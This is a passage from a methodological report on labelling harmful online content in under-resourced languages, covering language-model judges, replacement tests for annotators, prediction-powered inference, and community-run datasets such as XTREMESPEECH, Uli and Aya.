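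Before giving outsiders more than this, a project should test them on posts whose translation is misleading. Qualified speakers from more than one circle would choose the posts and agree on the answers. Suppose someone who understands such posts gets 90% right and someone who relies on a translator gets 30%. With ten posts and a pass mark of seven, about 99% of people who understand the posts would pass, compared with about 1% of those who rely on a translator. Two or three ordinary control tweets cannot separate the two groups nearly as well. The project would have to keep the test posts secret and replace them from time to time, because workers can share answers.

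A second check is to have outsiders and qualified speakers label the same few hundred posts independently. The project can then take the posts that qualified speakers called harmful and measure what share the outsiders missed, broken down by target and by whether the abuse is open or veiled. It also needs to know what share another qualified speaker would miss. If a second speaker misses 20% and the outsiders miss 25%, using outsiders adds few errors. If the outsiders miss 25% of open abuse but 80% of veiled abuse, they can help only with open abuse.

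## Can language models fill the gap?

Language models can label thousands of posts an hour, and they work to some extent in many languages where a project might find only three annotators. But a project that uses a model judge still needs people who can judge the posts themselves to measure how often the model is wrong.

### Setting up a judge and checking it

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) used a typical procedure in *IndicSafe*. They gave ten chatbots 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and health in each of 12 South Asian languages. They then had GPT-4o label all 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous, using definitions in its instructions, and briefly explain each choice. They set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero to make its labels more consistent. People then labelled 3,000 of the answers, and the researchers measured how often GPT-4o's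 labels matched the human ones.

Because a language model judged the other 57,000 answers, people didn't have to label them, but checking the model's judgments still required someone qualified in every language. A model's good result in Hindi is weak evidence that it will do well in Nepali, because it may have been trained on far less Nepali text.

The check also counts the human labels as correct, even when the judge detects an insult that every annotator missed. A project could ask other annotators to settle the disagreement, but if its pool is small, there may be nobody left to ask.

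### One judge in ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the largest public attempt to check a safety judge across languages. AI safety institutes and government offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada translated over 6,000 prompts to test two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and people at the institutes also reviewed the answers.

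| Language | Judge and reviewers differed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

The low figures are weak evidence that the judge was accurate, because the reviewers could see its verdicts. The sample annotation sheets show the judge's verdict and reasoning next to the column where the reviewer enters a label. Reviewers had to give a reason only when they disagreed with the judge. The Japanese team confirms that its reviewers had access to the judge's results and recommends hiding those results in future.

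Suppose a reviewer working alone would disagree with the judge on 20% of answers. If seeing the judge's verdict persuades the reviewer to accept it in three quarters of those cases, the recorded gap is only 5%. A judge that was wrong on 5% of answers could produce the same gap if its verdicts didn't influence the reviewer. The large Japanese gap is more informative because those reviewers overruled the judge despite seeing its reasons.

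A language model can be a poor judge even if it disagrees with human reviewers on only a few percent of answers. The Japanese team published separate counts for 800 answers to one set of prompts. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on only 59 of them, or 7.4%, but in all 59 cases the judge rated as acceptable an answer that the reviewers had found unacceptable. The reviewers found 111 answers unacceptable, so the judge missed 53% of them. Cohen's κ for the same counts is 0.60, which many researchers would consider respectable.

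The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. One user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The human reviewer did not accept this answer, but the judge did because of the warning.

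The ten figures are also hard to compare. Jailbreaking caused the most disagreement in every non-English test that included it, but the Cantonese test left it out. The French team found that the judge and the reviewers differed on acceptability in 3% of cases and on refusals in 8%, so the headline figure of 8.3% may mostly reflect refusals. Many answers weren't in the language being tested. One model answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin, and one answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. A judge could do well on such answers without understanding much Cantonese or Telugu.

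Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu had one annotator each. Korean had four reviewers, who often disagreed and sometimes changed their labels on a second reading. The Korean team reported that the model's output sometimes helped a reviewer reconsider. This may have improved some labels, but it also made them less useful as an independent check on the model.

The project also had not settled whose standards its Cantonese annotator, a fluent reader, should apply. The translations followed Hong Kong's dialect and culture, but Canada's institute judged the answers by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts useless as tests. One concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt was harmless. It would have been just as harmless in Hong Kong, which also protects works for 50 years after the author's death,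 but the two places differ on many other points of law.

### Judges in newer benchmarks

In *IndicSafe*, 18 bilingual annotators checked GPT-4o's labels. The average κ between GPT-4o and the annotators was about 0.64, from 0.69 for Hindi to 0.57 for Nepali. With about 250 answers per language, each κ has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, so the exact order of the languages is uncertain. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also report a κ of 0.67 between annotators, which makes GPT-4o look almost as reliable as a human annotator.

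The annotation process gives reasons to be less confident. Eighteen people covered 12 languages, an average of one and a half per language, and they were employees, so they may have made the same errors. Their guidelines mirrored GPT-4o's instructions and told them to use Google Translate if needed. The definitions also overlapped. An appropriate refusal could count as either "safe" or "refusal", so some of the disagreement may have been about wording rather than harm.

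An analysis of 400 answers found that the judge, GPT-4o, had labelled 33 unsafe answers as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe. If it labelled about 19% of the 400 as unsafe, as it did in the full dataset, it missed roughly a third of the unsafe answers.

The judge's errors could also explain part of the benchmark's main finding. When a chatbot was given the same prompt in all 12 languages, its answers all received the same safety label only 12.8% of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri interpret this as chatbots behaving differently in different languages. But a κ of 0.64 implies that the judge and a person chose different labels for about 24% of answers. If the judge mislabelled 24% of answers independently in each language, it would label all 12 correctly only about 4% of the time (0.76¹²), even if the chatbot behaved identically in all of them. The judge's errors are probably less independent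 than that, and some of the 24% must be human error, but the 12.8% still reflects the judge's inconsistency as well as the chatbots'.

In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) also relied on one judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to decide whether persuasive prompts in four Indian languages had led small open models to give harmful answers. They caution that fewer harmful answers in Punjabi may reflect poor Punjabi rather than better safety.

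Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used five models instead of one to label texts for *BabelSafe*, a benchmark of 51,000 items in 13 language settings. Each model received a safety rule drawn from local AI regulations and decided whether a text broke it. The team kept a text only if at least four of the five models agreed.

This procedure removes mistakes that only one or two models make, but it keeps those that four or five make together. Models often make the same mistakes; the nine judges described earlier were only about as informative as two independent ones. The procedure also discards the texts that divide the models, so the benchmark may leave out the cases where a human opinion would help most. GPT-5, one of the five models, had also extracted the rules and written some of the answers.

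Zhao and colleagues had ten Prolific annotators check each of 80 items per language. The annotators agreed with the models' labels 81.6% of the time. If safe and unsafe items were equally common, this would be a chance-corrected score of about 0.63, close to that of *IndicSafe*. Ten annotators per item is a much stronger check than one, but it was possible because Prolific had annotators for the languages studied, such as French, Korean and Turkish. It had none available for the African languages in *AfriHate*.

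| | Safety institutes | IndicSafe | BabelSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | One model | GPT-4o | Five models, at least four agreeing |
| Languages | 10 | 12 | 13 settings |
| People checking | One each for Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, four for Korean | 18 across all languages | 10 per sampled item |
| Result | Differed on up to 18.9% of cases | Average κ about 0.64 | 81.6% agreement |

Much of this evidence is already old. The institutes tested their models in or before February 2025. *IndicSafe* used a judge from 2024 and tested chatbots mostly from 2024 and 2025. Models have improved greatly since, and a current judge would probably make fewer of the mistakes above. *BabelSafe* used newer judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only in widely spoken languages. A project working in Tigrinya or Twi therefore can't assume that an old error rate still applies, or that a better score in French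 means a better score in its own language.

### Can a model replace an annotator?

A raw agreement score doesn't show whether a model is a good enough judge, because people also disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with individual annotators instead. The test needs at least three annotators to label the same 50 to 100 items.

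Suppose the annotators are A, B and C. The test leaves out A and checks, for each post, whether A's label or the model's agrees with more of B's and C's labels. It then calculates the share of posts on which the model did at least as well as A, and the share on which A did at least as well as the model. The model beats A if its share is significantly higher than A's share minus a small allowance, which researchers choose to reflect the lower cost of model labels.

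The test then repeats this for B and C and corrects for making several comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half the annotators, which here means two of the three. At least one of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tried passed on nine of their ten datasets.

Many projects divide posts among their annotators, so no fixed group labels everything. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) designed *ALTRA-TEST* for this situation. The test needs three human labels for each item, but they can come from different people each time. It works as follows:

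1. Draw a new set of posts at random from the original set, allowing repeats.
2. Take three human labels for each post and calculate agreement, usually with Krippendorff's α.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each post with the model's label and calculate agreement again.
4. Add an allowance to the second score, equal to a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − α).
5. Repeat this a few hundred times. The model passes if the adjusted second score is higher than the first in more than 95% of the repeats.

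If the human α is 0.60, for example, the allowance is 0.04. A model that replaces a person can pass if α falls to 0.58 and the result is stable across the repeats, but not if α falls to 0.50.

Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough. In simulations with 100 items, four possible labels and six annotators per item, the test accepted 88% of models that were more accurate than the simulated annotators. The researchers warn that tasks with two possible labels or few annotators need more items. A project that sorts posts into hate and not hate with three votes per post should therefore treat 100 posts, or 300 human labels, as a minimum.

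The test is also unreliable when people hardly agree. The allowance grows as people disagree more, and in the simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, which would exclude one Swahili dataset in the 2026 audit that scored 0.13.

With standard prompting, the 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Some of the models were released in 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.7 Flash. None of the 18 passed on Measuring Hate Speech, a large English dataset, so even the newest models could not automatically replace people in English.

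A model can also pass the test overall but fail with one group of annotators. On the DICES conversations, four models passed against the whole pool when each used its best prompt. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 groups based on age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. The other three models failed among Latinx raters. Testing by group requires three labels per item from every group, so it can't be done with a pool that has only one person from each.

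### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

A project may not need the right label for every post. It may only want to know what share of posts are harmful, or how often a filter is right. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to estimate such figures from many model labels and a few human ones. The model labels everything, and people label a random sample to measure the model's average error. Subtracting that error from the model's result gives the estimate:

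$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_j) - y_j\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model's label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), $y$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of posts with only a model label, and $n$ is the number with both labels.

Suppose a model flags 18% of 10,000 posts. On another 200 posts, labeled by both the model and people, the model flags 36 and people flag 30. The model wrongly flags ten posts and misses four harmful ones, so it overstates the share of harmful posts by 6/200, or 3 percentage points. Subtracting that from 18% gives a corrected estimate of 15%.

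The human labels alone would also give 15% (30/200), but with a margin of error of ±4.9 points. The combined estimate has a margin of ±3.7 points because the method uses the human labels only to estimate the model's error, which varies less from post to post than the labels themselves do. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 350 labels instead of 200.

The saving depends on how accurate the model is. If it had raised 23 false alarms and missed 17 harmful posts, the correction would still be 3 points, but the margin would grow to ±6.2, wider than with no model. *IndicSafe* found its judge least reliable in Nepali and Punjabi, and the saving is likely to be smallest in languages like these.

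A refinement avoids the loss by giving the model's labels a weight, λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that a suitable weight keeps the variance no higher than with human labels alone. If the model is useless, the weight should be zero, which leaves only the human labels. The sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also reduce to the ordinary ones when the model's labels are uninformative, so people have to label as many items as they would without the model.

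The method has conditions that small projects can easily break. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) list toxicity ratings among the method's uses and stress that the human-labelled items must come from the same population as the rest. If people label posts found with a list of insults and the model labels a random sample, the correction will be wrong. The model also must not have learned from the human labels that later correct it. Song and colleagues call reusing labels in this way "double-dipping" and show that it makes the margin of error too small. A team with only 300 human labels will be tempted to use them for both training and correction.

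Prediction-powered inference also doesn't correct individual labels. In the example, it doesn't identify which flagged posts are false alarms. It can improve a statistic about a dataset, but a filter trained on the model's labels would still learn the model's mistakes.

### When the annotators share a mistake

The replacement tests and prediction-powered inference all use the human labels as their standard, so any error the annotators share carries over into the results. Omar and colleagues say their test cannot detect errors that the model has in common with the annotators.

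Suppose the three annotators from Kano label a random sample of 200 posts from a Lagos collection. Half the posts contain *aboki*, and 40 of those use it as an insult. The annotators label all 100 posts containing *aboki* harmless. Of the other 100 posts, 50 are hateful. All three annotators recognise the hate in 35 of these, and each annotator alone misses it in five of the remaining 15. The true share of hateful posts is 90 out of 200, or 45%, but the share based on majority labels is 25%.

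Two models now label the same posts. The first labels every post correctly, and the second mislabels only the 40 *aboki* insults, perhaps because most of the Hausa text it was trained on came from the north.

| | Accurate model | Model that misses *aboki* |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled correctly | 200 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| α among the three annotators | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| α with the model replacing one of them | 0.60 | 0.91 |
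| Both replacement tests | Fails | Passes |
| Model's own estimate of hateful posts | 45% | 25% |
| Estimate after correction | 25% | 25% |

In the first replacement test, the accurate model matches the remaining annotators less often than the person it would replace does, because it disagrees with them about the 40 insults. With an allowance of 0.1, it beats none of the three. In the newer test, the same 40 disagreements lower α by far more than the allowance of about 0.01. The model with the annotators' blind spot passes both tests easily because it agrees with them about *aboki* and makes fewer mistakes elsewhere.

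Prediction-powered inference counts the accurate model's 40 extra labels as false alarms, so it subtracts 20 percentage points and lowers the correct estimate of 45% to 25%. If the same annotators labeled another 2,000 posts, the margin of error would shrink but the estimate would still be wrong.

The accurate model's disagreements are still useful if somebody looks at them, because all 40 concern the same word, and that might prompt the project to ask someone from Lagos. If three people from Lagos labelled the 200 posts and made only the 15 slips, the accurate model would pass both tests and the corrected estimate would be 45%.

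## Do community-run projects produce better labels?

Some projects respond to a shortage of qualified annotators by giving more control to the people who face the harm or deal with it at work. These people may choose the categories, collect the texts, label them, or do all three.

Four projects involve communities in very different ways. For *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) had local fact-checkers build XTREMESPEECH, a hate-speech dataset. For *The Uli Dataset*, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) recruited activists and researchers to label gendered abuse in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts for testing AI models. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a service that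 relies on Wikipedia's volunteers to label damaging edits.

| Project | Who chose the categories | Who labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTREMESPEECH | Researchers and fact-checkers | 13 fact-checkers, 2 to 4 per country | κ 0.08 to 0.35 |
| Uli | Activists and researchers | 16 activists and researchers, 5 or 6 per language | α 0.26 to 0.72 |
| Aya Red-teaming | The AI company Cohere | Paid native speakers, number not reported | Not reported |
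| Wikipedia edits | Wikimedia's team, after consulting editors | Volunteers, apparently one for Estonian | Not reported |

None of these projects had conventional annotators label the same texts for comparison, so none can show directly that its labels are better.

### Thirteen fact-checkers in four countries

Fact-checkers come across many hateful posts while investigating rumours and news stories. Anthropologists on the XTREMESPEECH team interviewed candidates and chose thirteen fact-checkers, eight women and five men, in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. None worked for a social-media company. The fact-checkers collected 20,297 passages from the platforms and messaging groups they already followed, and labelled each one as they entered it.

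The fact-checkers sorted passages into three categories. Derogatory speech is uncivil but usually does not need to be removed. Exclusionary speech calls for or implies excluding a vulnerable group, and dangerous speech has a reasonable chance of triggering harm. Both should normally be removed. The fact-checkers helped design these categories, although the definitions build on earlier academic work. They collected no neutral passages, so they only had to judge how extreme each passage was, which is harder than telling hate from ordinary talk.

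Local collectors can find posts that a keyword search would miss. One Kenyan post contains no slur but says people were taught that such horrible things "can only be found in Luo Nyanza". A reader has to know that the Luo are an ethnic group and Nyanza is their province to see that the post blames them for atrocities and could help justify revenge.

In Kenya, two men did all the labelling, and they disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin were ethnic minorities. These groups make up about 17% and 13% of the population and held political power at the time. One counted them as minorities because disputes often set them against everyone else. The other objected that they were among the largest groups and well represented in government. After several discussions, they agreed on a new target category, "large ethnic groups", and reviewed every passage they had labelled as aimed at an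 ethnic minority or an indigenous group.

The new category was the most common target in Kenya, with 45% of the target labels, and nobody used it in the other three countries. It also affected the labels for extremity, because the definition of dangerous speech requires a historically disadvantaged target. The gap in the scheme was noticed only because the two men disagreed about whether the Kikuyu were a minority.

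To check the labels, the team had a colleague in the same country relabel about 2,500 passages per country, roughly half the dataset, without seeing the original labels.

| Country | Fact-checkers | Raw agreement | κ, extremity | Intraclass correlation, extremity | κ, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3 | 86% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Germany | 4 | 68% | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| India | 4 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
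| Kenya | 2 | 58% | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Raw agreement in Brazil was high, but κ was near zero because 93% of the passages were derogatory, so chance alone would produce about 85% agreement. When a Brazilian fact-checker labelled a passage dangerous, a colleague agreed only 6% of the time.

Kenya's κ of 0.13 and intraclass correlation of 0.47 describe the same labels, but either score alone would give quite a different impression of them. κ counts every disagreement equally, while the intraclass correlation treats the categories as steps on a scale, so confusing neighbouring categories lowers it less than confusing the two extremes. The 0.47 also describes the average of two people's ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it corresponds to about 0.31 for one person.

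### Did the categories fit badly?

In their 2026 audit, Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories for Kenya's low κ. They argue that if trained local annotators cannot agree on these distinctions, their community probably does not share them. They add that agreement is highest in datasets whose categories the language community designed for itself.

The comparison with other datasets is weak evidence. *AfriHate* reports free-marginal κ, with scores of 0.75 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili. By the same formula, the labels from Kenya would score about 0.37 and those from Brazil about 0.79, although both used the same three categories. *AfriHate* also included neutral tweets, which are easier to agree on.

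XTREMESPEECH itself provides better evidence that the extremity scale was probably hard to use. Its two Kenyan annotators reached a κ of 0.50 on whom a passage targeted, but only 0.13 on how extreme it was. Carelessness or ignorance of Kenyan politics would have lowered both scores. Agreement on extremity was also low in every country.

Merging the two most extreme categories would not have improved agreement in Kenya. If the checked passages had the same mix of labels as the rest, the published agreement rates imply a κ of about 0.12 on whether a passage belonged in either category. The two men therefore disagreed just as much on the practical question of whether to remove a post.

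Part of the disagreement may come from how the team ran the check. Two of the five conditions a passage must meet to count as dangerous are that the speaker has great influence over the audience and an effective way to spread the message. The person who collected a post could see who had written it and where, but the colleague saw only the text and had to guess at both conditions. That would lower agreement even between people with identical standards.

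The fact-checkers' personal habits may also explain the low agreement. Maronikolakis and colleagues trained a language model on the Kenyan labels and tested it on other passages from the same fact-checkers. It recovered 47% of the exclusionary labels, while a fellow fact-checker had matched 12% in the agreement check. In India, the model recovered 74% of the dangerous labels, while fellow fact-checkers had matched 5%. The labels evidently follow patterns that the model could learn but fellow fact-checkers did not share. Each person may have applied their own standard consistently, or one may have collected most of the posts on a certain subject and labelled them all alike. Either would be surprising if the categories were too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

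The audit's conclusion may be right, but the Kenyan score can't establish it. A κ of 0.13 could mean that Kenyans in general don't share these distinctions, or that one of these two men applied them in an unusual way.

### Activists as annotators

Uli is a browser plug-in that hides abusive posts from its user. The project, led by the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech, began with interviews and discussions with over thirty activists and researchers. The participants wanted the plug-in to catch abuse that platforms allow, and they did not mind if it hid too much. Arora and colleagues therefore chose a broader definition of gendered abuse than a platform might.

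Four members of the team then spent three months labelling batches of posts and simplifying their categories. They opened the task to outside activists once agreement among themselves passed 0.3. The new annotators practised in pairs on about a hundred posts at a time and discussed their differences. Many disagreements arose because the posts lacked context and each person had imagined a different speaker or target. The team responded by splitting its question about gendered abuse in two. One asks whether a post is abuse when directed at a person of a marginalised gender, and the other asks whether it is abuse when not directed at such a person. Annotators also answered a question about explicit or aggressive language.

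| | Hindi | English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who stayed to the end | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Posts | 7,714 | 7,638 | 7,914 |
| Share with only one annotator | 79% | 79% | 81% |
| α, gendered abuse (label 1) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| α, gendered abuse (label 2) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| α, explicit or aggressive | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.72 |

These scores suggest that activists don't agree too readily just because they share a cause. The Tamil group, which agreed most, was also the most international of the three. But low agreement doesn't rule out a shared leaning. Five feminists can disagree about many individual posts and still all label posts harmful more readily than most Tamil speakers would.

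About 80% of the posts had only one annotator. With agreement this low, the label on each of those posts depends heavily on who happened to receive it.

Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the questions. A post that is abusive when aimed at nobody in particular should also be abusive when aimed at a woman. Yet one Tamil annotator marked 234 posts as abusive only when not aimed at a woman, and 29 as abusive only when aimed at one. Another annotator put 2 posts in the first category and 679 in the second. They labelled different numbers of posts, but that would not reverse the pattern. They may have read the questions in opposite ways.

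The published explanations would not have prevented this. Arora and colleagues assign plain misogyny to the question about undirected abuse in one place and to the question about directed abuse in another. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues, 2024), a report on a competition that used the data, numbers the two questions the other way round. A developer who trains a filter on "label 1" might be training it on the wrong question. Arora's team released each annotator's labels, so other people can at least look for such reversals.

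### Global and local harms

The native speakers who built the Aya Red-teaming dataset had less say. Cohere gave them nine categories of harm, such as self-harm and hate speech, and asked for prompts that might draw a harmful answer from a model. The speakers wrote 7,419 prompts, translated them into English and marked each harm as global (recognisable to people everywhere) or local. In one Filipino prompt, the writer asks why the Badjao should not be educated. The harm is marked local because a reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the education system has left out.

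The share of local prompts ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. That range is hard to interpret because the guidelines warn annotators that "many submissions" had the wrong answer to the local-or-global question, and Aakanksha and colleagues report neither how many people wrote the prompts nor how often a second person agreed with the label. The question is also an odd one for local experts, who know what causes offence at home but would need to know what people elsewhere would recognise as harmful to mark a harm as global.

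The local prompts do seem useful for training. Aakanksha and colleagues used another model to produce variations on some of the prompts and trained models to avoid harmful answers. With their best-balanced training method, a model trained only on local harms gave harmful answers to 7.6% of local prompts and 8.0% of global ones. A model trained only on global harms did worse on both, at 10.7% and 12.2%.

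However, GPT-4 judged those answers, and it was much more lenient than native speakers. Native speakers found 57% of the original model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 found 31% harmful. The two agreed on 67% of the answers, which Aakanksha and colleagues describe as high agreement. Nobody re-examined the disputed answers, so it is unclear whether native speakers recognised harms that GPT-4 missed or applied a stricter standard.

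### Volunteers on smaller Wikipedias

Wikipedia's labels record damage to articles rather than harm to people, but its smaller language editions also depend on a few competent people. Halfaker and Geiger explain that a reasonably good vandalism model can mean 90% fewer edits need checking, so one or two part-time volunteers can protect a small edition. A language community asks for a model, a team at the Wikimedia Foundation helps define it, and volunteers label a sample of edits.

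The communities mostly label with categories that somebody else wrote. The steps for Indonesian, listed on Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, include translating a standard form that asks whether an edit was damaging and whether its author acted in good faith. The steps also include listing trusted groups of users and having software label some edits in advance. If the software assumes that trusted users' edits are harmless, volunteers won't see any damage those users do.

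These campaigns can depend on very few people. The maintainer who closed the Estonian campaign on Wikimedia Phabricator credited one volunteer with having "done the work". Vietnamese volunteers took about five years to supply 4,916 of the 5,000 labels requested, according to *Complete viwiki edit quality campaign* (Halfak, 2016). That campaign seems to have asked for one label per edit, in which case nobody could have measured agreement between annotators.

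One of the Vietnamese labellers then advised against relying on the result. The labeller estimated that bots had made 50–70% of the edits and that at most 5% were damaging, which would leave fewer than 250 damaging edits to train on. The maintainers had meant to exclude bots, but some Vietnamese bots lacked the usual marker. The labeller recognised them by their names, which an outsider might not have done.

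Even a simple form can confuse people. In the English Wikipedia data, Wikimedia Phabricator shows 203 edits labelled as both harmless and made in bad faith, a combination that a maintainer thought "should be impossible". The form used "yes" and "no" buttons for both questions, so a volunteer could easily press the wrong one. The maintainers decided to replace them with "damaging/good" and "good-faith/bad-faith". About 200 errors is a small share of roughly 20,000 edits, but it is a large number compared with the 743 damaging edits in the English model's data.

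### What a community gains and risks

Community-run projects most clearly improve coverage. Fact-checkers found the post about Luo Nyanza, and a Filipino speaker knew to write about the Badjao. The Kenyan target category is strong evidence that local people can also improve the categories. There is less evidence that their individual labels are more accurate. Arora and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which classifiers trained on feminist activists' labels did better than those trained on amateurs' labels, but such a result depends partly on whose labels are used to test the classifiers.

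Community control may also build trust. Tattle named all but one of its annotators as co-authors, and Wikipedia editors request models for their own use. Neither project seems to have measured whether people outside it trusted the labels more.

Self-selection is a serious problem when the same people find and label the posts. XTREMESPEECH has 1,361 passages labelled dangerous from India and 16 from Germany. Maronikolakis et al. attribute the low German figure to stricter regulation of speech, which may be right, but the Indian figure depends heavily on who did the labelling, since the labellers' colleagues agreed with only 5% of the dangerous labels. The dataset also can't show what the fact-checkers overlooked, because it contains only what they chose to collect. In Kenya, the two fact-checkers who decided which attacks on women to include were both men.

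Shared politics matters less when the project is open about its purpose. A person who installs Uli has chosen to see fewer hostile posts, so a low threshold for what counts as hostile suits them. A platform that used the same labels to delete posts for everyone would impose that choice on people who had not made it.

A project that relies on committed volunteers is vulnerable when they leave. Twenty people began work on Uli and sixteen finished. The team reassigned posts as people left, but still ended up with fewer labels than it had planned. The number of annotators is also uncertain, since Vaidya and colleagues put it at eighteen and the original paper's appendix lists seventeen.

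### Did a separate group check the labels?

None of the four projects reports having a separate group relabel its texts. In XTREMESPEECH, every check came from a colleague on the same country's team. Maronikolakis and colleagues acknowledge that they had "a close circle of annotators" in each country and may have missed some marginalised groups.

A later project in the same four countries had the same limitation. For *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection* (Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze, 2024), three annotators in Brazil, four in Germany, four in India and two in Kenya compiled a list of slurs and names for targeted groups. Colleagues from the same country checked each term, and their discussions did improve the list. For instance, they listed the German word *Schwule* both as a name that gay men use for themselves and as a slur.

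The Uli competition tested classifiers against labels from the project's own annotators. Cohere asked native speakers to judge models' answers, but not to confirm which harms were local. Wikipedia comes closest to an outside check, because editors who took no part in the labelling use the models every day, and the team revises the models based on their reports. Those editors are more likely to notice when a model flags a good edit than when it misses a damaging one.

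Cost alone does not explain the lack of a separate check. XTREMESPEECH paid €1.50 for each original passage, about €30,000 in all, and €1 for each passage relabelled. At the relabelling rate, two people from another Kenyan organisation could each have relabelled 500 passages for €1,000 in total.

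## Which safeguards improve the labels?

Small projects can use other safeguards besides having a separate group relabel some of the posts. Some prevent mistakes before labelling starts, while others help find them afterwards. Much of the evidence on these safeguards is indirect, because projects have seldom labelled the same texts with and without one.

### Recruiting and labelling

Recruiting annotators from separate networks reduces the errors they share. A project might hire two speakers from a university, two from a radio station and two from a church in another region, then ask each of them who else in the pool they know. If this lowered the correlation between annotators' errors from 0.5 to 0.1, three votes would count as 2.5 independent ones instead of 1.5. The support for this safeguard is mostly arithmetic like this, because projects rarely compare labels from annotators recruited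 through one network with labels from annotators recruited through several.

A pool of annotators can be narrow even in a language with hundreds of millions of speakers. In *Estimating Ground Truth in a Low-labelled Data Regime*, Reyero Lobo, Mensio and colleagues (2022) analysed Spanish tweets that 24 volunteers had labelled as racist or not for a data-science competition. Only three of the volunteers were Black. Nine of the 24 belonged to the organising committee or had links with it, ten worked for the sponsors, and five had come through social media.

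Annotators should label each post before they discuss it, as those in Myanmar did, and the project should keep those first labels. Otherwise the project may count one person's opinion three times. Having annotators work in different places also helps, because they are less likely to talk about the posts as they label.

Adjudication settles ties and corrects slips, but it misses shared errors if the adjudicator reads only disputed posts. With little extra work, the adjudicator can check for these errors by also reading 50 randomly chosen posts that the annotators agreed on. In the earlier example where three annotators gave one joint judgment on half the posts, about seven of the 50 would have wrong labels, compared with about one if their errors had been independent. The check works only if the adjudicator comes from another network and judges the posts before seeing the votes.

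Some projects skip adjudication and discard the disputed posts. Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025) measured the effect of this in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*. They had three annotators label each of about 11,000 Turkish tweets and trained one classifier only on tweets with unanimous labels. It had a macro F1 of 88 on other unanimous tweets but 73 on a test that also included tweets with a clear but not unanimous majority. A classifier trained on both kinds of tweets scored 83 on the same test. Leaving disputed tweets out of the training data therefore made the classifier worse, and leaving them out of the test as well would make it look better than it was.

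Showing annotators some posts twice measures how often they agree with themselves, which identifies careless annotators and unclear guidelines. In the Spanish data, some posts were repeated by accident. One message reported that an eight-year-old servant in Pakistan had been killed for letting parrots escape, and ended "Wellcome to Europe!" Every volunteer who saw it twice gave it contradictory labels. The message suggests that immigrants will bring such crimes to Europe but contains no insult, so the contradictions may be due more to unclear guidelines than to careless volunteers.

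A common set is a group of posts that every annotator labels. Without one, a project may not be able to tell a strict annotator from one who received worse posts. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) had 11,143 American crowd workers rate overlapping sets of comments. Each worker rated 26 comments, including six from a small reference set. The other 20 came in groups of four, and each group went into four different batches. Chains of shared comments therefore linked every worker to every other. A project with six annotators can simply have everyone label the same 100 posts.

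### Asking people outside the pool

Having members of the targeted group review labels addresses a failure that more votes from the same pool can't fix. Dehghan and colleagues repeat an example from Fleisig and others in which seven people judge the statement "women should just stay in the kitchen". Four of the five men find it inoffensive, while the other man and both women find it offensive, so the majority label is "not offensive".

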